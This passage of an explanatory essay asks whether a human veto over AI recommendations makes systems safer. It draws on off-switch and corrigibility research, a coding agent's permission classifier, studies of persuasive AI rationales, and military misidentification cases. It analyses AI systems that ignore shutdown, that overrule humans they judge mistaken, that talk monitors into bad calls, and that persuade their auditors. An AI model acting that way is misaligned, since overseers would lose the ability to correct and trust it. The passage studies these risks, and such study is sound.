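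Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for human error. They describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. There may be a fault in the car's driving, but a toddler is unlikely to understand it or respond well. For a more general case they assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and they derive

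Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is how quickly her willingness to approve rises as the action gets better. If her approval doesn't depend on the action's quality, π′ is zero and only the loss from being overruled remains. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and her approval depends strongly on how good the action is.

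The analysis assumes that its error-prone human makes mistakes mainly when little depends on the choice. That seems reasonable for Alice, who would probably notice a dreadful hotel, but it is much less reasonable for a person facing an opaque recommendation, because a larger danger is not necessarily easier to see.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and this model of error. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain and loss, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. These are the five quantities in the grid example under other names, and the last line of their proof gives the same expression for the result with a veto. (The theorem as printed has a slip, with the chance that the human is right about a bad action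 where the chance that she is wrong belongs.)

Neth objects that Rob may misread Alice even if she knows her own mind, perhaps because the line is bad and he hears "yes" as "no". If Rob is already confident that she would want the hotel, even a low error rate can make asking her worse than booking outright. Suppose the hotel's value to her is anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so her veto adds only 0.5. If Rob mishears her with probability *e*, whichever answer she gives, the veto is worth 0.5 − 41*e*, which falls to zero at an error rate of about 1.2%. With the original range of −40 to 60, the veto is worth 8 − 26*e*, and Rob could mishear almost a third of her answers before asking stopped being worthwhile.

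### When the machine knows more

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In this version, the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the result depends on whether either has information that the other lacks.

The human's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the AI has already observed. There is then a best joint policy in which the AI never waits for her decision. If instead the AI's observations add nothing to hers, there is a best joint policy in which it always waits. Neither the human nor the AI has to know everything for these results to hold.

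This nearly proves the ceremonial view for one kind of case. If everything on the grid manager's screen comes from the program's own data, and the program also has an accurate description of what she values, her veto can't improve the average result. The repair crew's phone call gives her information the program doesn't have, so her veto could then improve it.

Most real cases are presumably mixed, and Garber and colleagues give an example in which the AI should ask only some of the time. A user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

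| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is negative, and approve on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Asking is useful for new code because it can crash her computer and she has the information to prevent that. Old code can do little harm, so her refusals would mostly block jobs worth 3.

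Garber and colleagues show that giving the human better information sometimes makes the AI's best policy less deferential. Their results assume that the human is rational, that asking the human has no drawbacks, and that the human and the AI interact only once and have the same objective.

The machine's decision to ask can be informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is collapsing, but the floor operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, so her expected gain from approving it is 49. She would refuse only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34%. If she treats the robot's question as routine, she says yes and the stack falls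 into the aisle.

But if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the question serves as a warning and the operator stops the grab. Tong calculates that this arrangement yields 96 more on average than never asking, after subtracting 100 per question and accounting for the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values.

The grid manager gets no such warning, because the program requests her approval every evening. When every plan requires sign-off, a request doesn't distinguish doubtful plans from the rest. The program could flag those plans, but only for dangers it can detect. If its data don't show that the line is out of service, it won't flag the plan.

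### Obedience as insurance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a machine should ignore a person who knows less than it does. In its model, a human gives a robot an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. One kind of robot obeys every order. Another uses the orders as evidence to estimate what she wants, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

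Among robots that estimate what the human wants, the best one provably never does worse on average than an obedient robot. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. The estimating robot has to disobey sometimes to gain anything from its independence, and in the long run it follows orders only when they are the best available. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her.

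The result depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues analyse, an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, the robot has to learn only the weights, and each decision is independent of the last. When they simulated robots whose lists of features left out some that mattered to the human, the robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some would have done better to obey every order. Robots whose lists included irrelevant features still did better than they would have by always obeying, and they disobeyed less than a robot with exactly the right list.

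The grid program could easily have such a gap. Suppose its designers measured the harm from an outage by the number of households affected and the hours without power, and left out medical equipment. When the manager refuses to cut off the district with the dialysis clinic, her refusal looks like a mistake, because no weighting of households and hours explains it. A program that had learned to discount her mistakes would overrule her in cases like this, where she is right. It would also underestimate *p*, so any threshold it calculated for her veto would be too strict.

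Obedience is, in this sense, a form of insurance. The manager's mistakes do some harm on ordinary evenings, but her veto protects against the possibility that the program has left out something she cares about. But if the program is right about her wishes and wrong about how much current a line can carry, her veto helps only if she happens to know something about the line.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot could test itself for missing features. In their experiment, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often it would have followed an order if it had based its estimate on that order alone. A robot with a complete list of features would almost always have followed the order. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its list is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. The test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others.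 Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that a machine with a faulty model may not obey the veto. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns from a person's behaviour what she wants.) In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has reversed part of the machine's goal. In half of those cases, the machine ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This makes the expected value of the game negative for the human, whatever she does. Hard-wiring the machine to obey the shutdown instruction raises that value to 0.9, but this fails if the machine can find a way to avoid the button. Carey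 calls the earlier theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because a button is meant for cases where everything else has gone wrong.

Other replies have tested the remaining assumptions. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a 100-round game. If the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it may stay on because its next one might be good. They solve this by also letting the human say "wait", which gives the human an option beyond a veto. They also point out that people make more mistakes as plans get longer, and that asking about every small step takes so much attention that the machine becomes practically useless. Neth adds that a machine may prefer not to learn from a refusal at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes a machine that maximises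 expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to ask.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a different design, in which deference to humans is a separate goal that outranks the machine's task. The machine's obedience wouldn't depend on its estimate of how well informed the person was. This makes the veto more secure but doesn't improve her judgement. A grid program built this way would obey a manager who refused plans at random just as it would obey one who had spoken to the repair crew.

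## How do people use a veto over machine recommendations?

People who can veto a machine's recommendations approve most of them, including many bad ones. The share of bad recommendations they stop depends heavily on the task, and in one large recent test an automatic check stopped more than six times as many as people did. People sometimes use the veto well, mostly in tasks where they would do better than the machine if each worked alone.

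### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it asked permission by default before running many of those commands, and the user could approve or refuse each one. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has handed most of these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks commands. The company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why and includes an experiment on how well people used the veto.

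A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their responses to the prompts. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. A classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

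The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of inattention "approval fatigue". Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often, which could account for some of the fall.

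In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone isn't alarming, because most commands are presumably harmless. But many people would apparently rather not have this veto. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

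The experiment measured how often testers refused dangerous commands, but Anthropic doesn't say how often they refused harmless ones. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, and less than twice as likely late in a session. This comparison is rough because the 3% comes from a different group of people, but it suggests that the testers' refusals weren't purely random and that the main problem was how rarely they refused.

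### What the veto added to the classifier

The comparison between 13.6% and 89% treats the person and the classifier as alternatives, but a company could also use both and stop a command if either one rejects it. Besides the totals, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtracting these from the totals gives the other counts needed to work out how using both would have gone.

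| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the classifier alone. Nearly all of the testers' refusals duplicated the classifier's.

The testers caught even fewer of the classifier's misses than their low hit rate would predict. If a tester's chance of refusing had nothing to do with whether the classifier had missed the command, the testers would have caught 13.6% of its 116 misses, or about 16, but they caught only 6. Assuming the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred such studies. Presumably some of the commands looked innocent to everybody. One coding study can't settle whether people and machines generally fail on the same cases.

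Six extra catches could still be worth having if each one saved a company's database. That also depends on how many harmless commands people refuse and how much time they spend answering prompts, which the experiment did not measure.

These numbers should be treated with some caution. Anthropic published them to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wrecked it. More importantly for opaque recommendations, a professional who read the prompt carefully could have recognised many of these commands as dangerous from the text alone. The experiment therefore tests attention more than comprehension, and it doesn't show what the grid manager would do with one plan an evening that she couldn't evaluate however carefully she read it.

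The design also removed an advantage that real users have, because testers on an artificial project don't have their own intentions to check the agent's actions against. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier post, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would know whether she had meant that. Garber and colleagues' result about redundant observations suggests that a veto would add little when the person lacks this knowledge.

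That earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, and Anthropic warned against replacing careful human review with it on high-stakes systems. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Data from real sessions partly address the worry about artificial projects. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on real projects, so they had private knowledge, but the sessions with manual approval still had the higher rate of harm. However, nobody assigned users to a mode, so those who approve by hand may do different work,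 and flagged sessions are an unusual sample.

### Explanations that persuade

Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's messages, including its account of what it is doing, from the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". They left only the user's messages and the bare commands. When they included the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on their test set.

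Designers usually add an explanation to a machine's recommendation, hoping it will help the person catch mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this in a real competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. They recruited 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and most of the others business students, to screen 48 entries to a global health challenge. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the entries and failing 28. Each evaluator screened some of the entries under two of three conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or its recommendations with a written rationale. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per entry.

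The evaluators made the final decision, and could reverse the recommendation as well as block it, so they had slightly more than a veto. This is how often they ended up agreeing with GPT-4:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

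Evaluators who saw no advice disagreed with GPT-4 on 46% of decisions. Seeing its recommendation without any reasons cut disagreement to 27%, a reduction of about two-fifths.

The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 failed an entry on subjective grounds, such as whether it was good enough to deserve a reader's time. Without a recommendation, evaluators passed 76% of these entries. The bare recommendation lowered the pass rate by 20.3 percentage points, and the recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 31.8 points. When GPT-4 failed an entry on factual grounds, such as the lack of a prototype, adding the rationale had no significant effect. Overall, the experts were about as easily swayed as the students.

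The evaluators who read a rationale were judging a piece of persuasive writing about a matter of opinion, not GPT-4's reasoning in any strict sense. Lane and colleagues stress that the model generates its rationale as plausible text, and that this text doesn't record how it reached the decision.

Deferring more is a mistake only if it makes decisions worse. The results on decision quality, which rely on outside judges' ratings, have changed between versions of the work. In the draft, evaluators who saw recommendations alone chose better entries than those who also saw rationales or had no advice. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and finds that both kinds of advice led to better choices than no advice. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright,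 2026) quotes a newer version, which finds that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. That version attributes the difference to a loss of "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation.

According to all three versions, adding rationales to the advice made people more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions. This casts some doubt on Schulman's proposal that an AI should teach its approver the rationale before she decides, although a lesson with a quiz demands a good deal more than reading 200 words under a timer. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and entries on which reasonable people differ.

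Other experiments had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were and found no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with a prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions with AI help, and explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

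MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at the fashion company Tapestry, which found that people do not always trust a model more when they can see how it makes its recommendations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance under particular conditions, especially when engaging with the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a reason to make the effort. A proof that someone can check line by line might meet those conditions, but an essay on why an entry lacks promise probably doesn't.

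### Hundreds of experiments on average

The review that Wilson and colleagues cited, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers more than a hundred experiments. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the machines were much weaker than today's.

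Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the spread among results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23), which is the shortfall Wilson and colleagues reported. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when deciding whether to veto a recommendation.

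The shortfall depended on who was better alone: *g* was −0.54 where the AI was and 0.46 where the people were. Two tasks from a single experiment, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. For example, someone who knows birds notices when the AI has misidentified one, while someone who does little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews has little basis for overruling it.

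The case where the AI is better than the person matters most for a final human decision, because organisations usually adopt a machine for its superior performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists radiology, baggage screening and face matching among the fields where researchers have found that people with AI do worse than the AI alone. But most such experiments measure average accuracy or something similar. A supervisor who lowered accuracy by four points but reliably stopped the one disastrous error would count as a failure in the hotel-review table, even though that supervisor might be well worth employing.

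The overall loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 has reappeared in their review of generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). The October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss in the earlier review disappeared when the team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that people were learning to work with better tools.

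The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The ranges of uncertainty in the two reviews overlap, so the reviews don't show that the loss has grown. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new review, and the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, which seems to contradict the work on rationales. But the gain is relative to people working alone. If an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more closely will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the explanation. Explanations could therefore raise scores and still make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the only thing a veto is for.

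### Overrides at work

Outside the laboratory, researchers can easily count how often people override a machine, but it is hard to tell whether those people were right. If a judge detains a defendant whom a risk score marked as safe, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended if released. The outcome is visible only for defendants the judge releases, a problem statisticians call selective labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes getting around this by randomly assigning which cases come with a recommendation and comparing the decisions judges make with and without one.

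Without a design like this, an override rate is nearly impossible to interpret. Green discusses overrides by both judges and child-welfare staff. An evaluation suggests that the staff's overrides corrected errors, but no evaluation suggests the same of the judges' overrides.

Hiring is a little easier to study because a firm can see how the people it hires turn out. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes work by Hoffman and colleagues on 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's ranking, the average hire turned out worse. Many managers seem to have acted on hunches that were less informative than the test. But the result is a correlation, and managers who struggle to fill jobs might both make more exceptions and hire weaker staff. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cautions that the finding doesn't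 mean less discretion is better everywhere.

### What might raise useful refusals

The aim is to raise the hit rate without also raising the false-refusal rate. The evidence that any particular remedy does this is much weaker than the evidence of the problem, and many recommended remedies are still only proposals.

Asking people to make fewer and larger decisions has some support. Claude Code users refuse 3% of single commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a user can compare a plan with what she wanted without having to follow the code. But she can also ask for a better plan, which the grid manager can't do, so some of these rejections are probably requests for revision. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, and nobody planted bad plans to measure how many users would catch them.

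If fatigue causes the fall from 17% to 5% during a session, that is another reason to show fewer prompts. In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. A prompt then signals that something may be wrong, much as the question from Tong's warehouse robot does. People might answer such prompts more carefully than routine ones, but the August post has no figures on whether they do.

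Dividing the work differently may help more than improving the last step. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task. The paper treats this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may differ from the others in many ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. A grid company trying this might ask its manager to confirm which lines are in service, which she can find out, and leave the optimisation to the program.

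People may also need to know how their past decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review and found that most had overlooked design features that help people learn. It also found tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together in studies that told participants the outcomes. That fits the hypothesis about bird-watchers, since a person can hardly learn when to overrule a machine if she never hears whether she was right. The grid manager would learn what happened after the plans she approved, but often not what would have happened under those she refused.

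Planted test cases are a natural way to give people both feedback and a reason to stay alert, but that reason fades as machines improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises Bastani and Cachon's argument that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply when errors become rare, so a firm may sensibly choose to use no human, or even a less reliable machine that keeps its staff alert.

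When bad plans are rare, the manager has little incentive to check for them, and planting fake ones would give her more. Suppose that checking a grid plan properly takes effort the manager values at $1, that a check always exposes a bad plan, and that her employer pays her for each bad plan she catches. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, the reward has to exceed $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. If the employer replaces one plan in 50 with a fake bad one, she will see about 21 bad plans in every 1,000, and a reward of about $48 is enough. She must not be able to tell the fakes from real plans, and the employer has to reveal each fake soon enough for her to deal with the actual plan within her ten minutes.

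Anthropic's experiment was a planted test, so it shows that an organisation can measure its reviewers' hit rate by planting cases. Because each tester saw only one planted case, the experiment doesn't show that planting them improves the hit rate. Spatola wants public agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. He reports that in his own research, people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later went wrong. If so, a test on a reviewer's first day would overstate how well she will detect errors once she relies on the system.

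Spatola also proposes that officials' right to override should work in practice and not only on paper. The grid manager has to defend her refusals but not her approvals, so her employer could treat a well-grounded refusal as good work even if the refused plan later proves to have been fine. This remains a proposal, and the managers Hoffman and colleagues studied were free to make exceptions but had worse hires where they made the most. A manager who faced no penalty for refusing could act on a bad mood as easily as on the repair crew's phone call, and rewarding her for every refusal, whatever the reason, would be worse.

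## Does a person fail in different ways from the machine?

A person can be far less reliable than a machine and still make it safer, as long as the two tend to miss different things. Suppose the grid program's internal checks let through 1% of the dangerous plans it generates, and the duty manager would let through 50%. If her lapses are unrelated to the program's, she stops half of the dangerous plans that reach her, so only 0.5% get past both checks, even though she is fifty times as likely as the program to miss one. Engineers call this redundancy, and they rely on it when they give an airliner a second engine.

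The share of dangerous plans that get past both checks is *m* × *q*, where *m* is the program's miss rate and *q* is the manager's miss rate among the plans the program misses. Her miss rate over all dangerous plans doesn't determine *q*. If she catches half of them overall, she could still miss every plan the program misses, so that 1% get through and her check adds nothing. With luck, she could instead catch all the plans the program misses, and none would get through.

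The hit rate *h* is 1 − *q*, because a bad recommendation has by definition already passed the program's own checks. A test that plants every kind of bad plan, including plans the program would have caught, doesn't measure *h* and probably overstates it. In Anthropic's coding experiment, the testers did worse than usual on the commands that the classifier had missed.

One reason *q* can be high is common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats both safeguards. If a broken sensor reports that a line is in service, the program's plan relies on that line and the manager's screen also shows it in service. Suppose half of the program's misses come from faults like this. The manager misses all of those and half of the rest, so 0.75% of dangerous plans get through. Training her to catch 90% of the rest lowers the figure only to 0.55%, whereas with independent errors it would fall to 0.1%.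 Greater attention can't lower it below the 0.5% that comes from shared faults.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known example of a person catching a machine's error is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, an alarm went off and the system indicated that the United States had fired five ballistic missiles. Tensions were high, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people.

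Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to pass warnings to his superiors, according to Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Accounts differ on what he did next. The historian DePastino credits him with saving the world through "inaction", while Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, says he called the warning a false alarm. Either way, he was judging a report, and other people would have decided whether to retaliate. They might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody can be sure he prevented a war.

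According to Physics Today, Petrov later said he relied mainly on the small number of missiles reported, because he expected a real American attack to be a crippling barrage. He also doubted the satellite technology, which was new. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, but it would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so at first this was little evidence of a false alarm.

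None of this required Petrov to inspect how Oko processed its satellite data. Oko reported five missiles, which he knew was a strange number. The radar was a separate instrument, so a fault in the satellites would not affect it.

This one success can't show how often people catch a machine's errors. An officer who caught only one false alarm in twenty might still have caught this one. People also retell the story because it went well, which makes it a poor sample of what officers do. It gives no information about false refusals, since an officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well that night. The United States never launched an attack, so there is no record of how often such officers would have dismissed a real alarm.

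### Crews who believed the screen

Twenty years later, American soldiers in Kuwait got a similar warning and had the authority to fire. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery tracked a British Tornado jet coming in to land. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

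The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a nearly textbook common-cause failure. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded signal to identify them as friendly. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Partly because the jet did not reply, the computer classified it as a missile. Querying the transponder was also an obvious way to catch that mistake, but that got no reply either.

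The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with it they would probably have recognised the jet as friendly. Their training had covered generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to identify false alarms. Nobody had given the Patriot crew the kind of knowledge Petrov had of what a real attack should look like.

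The Army had also taught its crews to trust the system. MIT Technology Review quotes a US defence task force that called this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks. That is a serious argument, because a crew that stops to question each track during a heavy attack may be killed, but there was no such attack that night.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army more than a decade earlier about relying on automatic mode. In April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that in automatic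 mode this order would make the first available launcher fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could generate "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The three groups were probably all looking at the same interference, so their agreement would not count as three separate confirmations.

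Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in that war. Like Petrov's night, this count doesn't give a hit rate, because it leaves out any false tracks that crews declined to fire on.

### When the machine was right

People also make mistakes of their own. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from a nearby airport used by civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Several crew members had reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing the whole time.

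The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate. It could not explain the altitude reports. Three other people on watch supported the man who made the reports, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it was "not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently".

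Aegis didn't recommend firing, and identifying the aircraft was the crew's job, so this was not a failed veto. But it does show that the redundancy argument also applies in reverse, with the machine checking the person. If the rules had required the crew's reading to match the computer's altitude record, the contradiction would have come out before the launch. It is doubtful that this would have saved the airliner, because the chairman thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have settled the captain's decision.

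Even these human errors may have come partly from the machine. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, describes how the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *Machine Failing* adds that the display did not indicate whether a contact was climbing or descending, although Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had fought for this feature. Operators had to work it out themselves during the battle by subtracting readings taken at different times.

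### A reviewer who hears the machine's case

In each of these cases, the display shaped what people believed without anyone intending it to. An explanation written by the grid program would likewise leave out anything the program had missed, so the manager wouldn't learn of it.

A system that can hold a conversation may persuade her as well as limit what she knows. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

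The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. There were cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still won against every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
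| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

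Volume seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A company could impose similar limits on a system that explains itself to a reviewer. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, which is a lot of influence for a system to have over the person checking it.

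The findings on accuracy are more worrying for a veto. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). If a reviewer were equally bad at telling true claims from false ones, a persuasive case for a plan would be little evidence that the plan was good.

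There is no direct evidence here that an engineer reviewing a grid company's plan would be persuaded. The experts in the paper's title did the persuading, and their audience was paid online volunteers giving opinions on politics. The volunteers had no duty to catch errors, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. The experimenters had also instructed the AI to persuade, which a grid company presumably wouldn't do. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but that doesn't show how much knowledge protects people from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but didn't test it. An engineer reviewing a plan in her own field might be much harder to persuade, or she might also struggle with 37 claims in 14 minutes.

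When the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters for elections, but it would come too late to help a manager who has ten minutes to decide.

### Proposals made to pass

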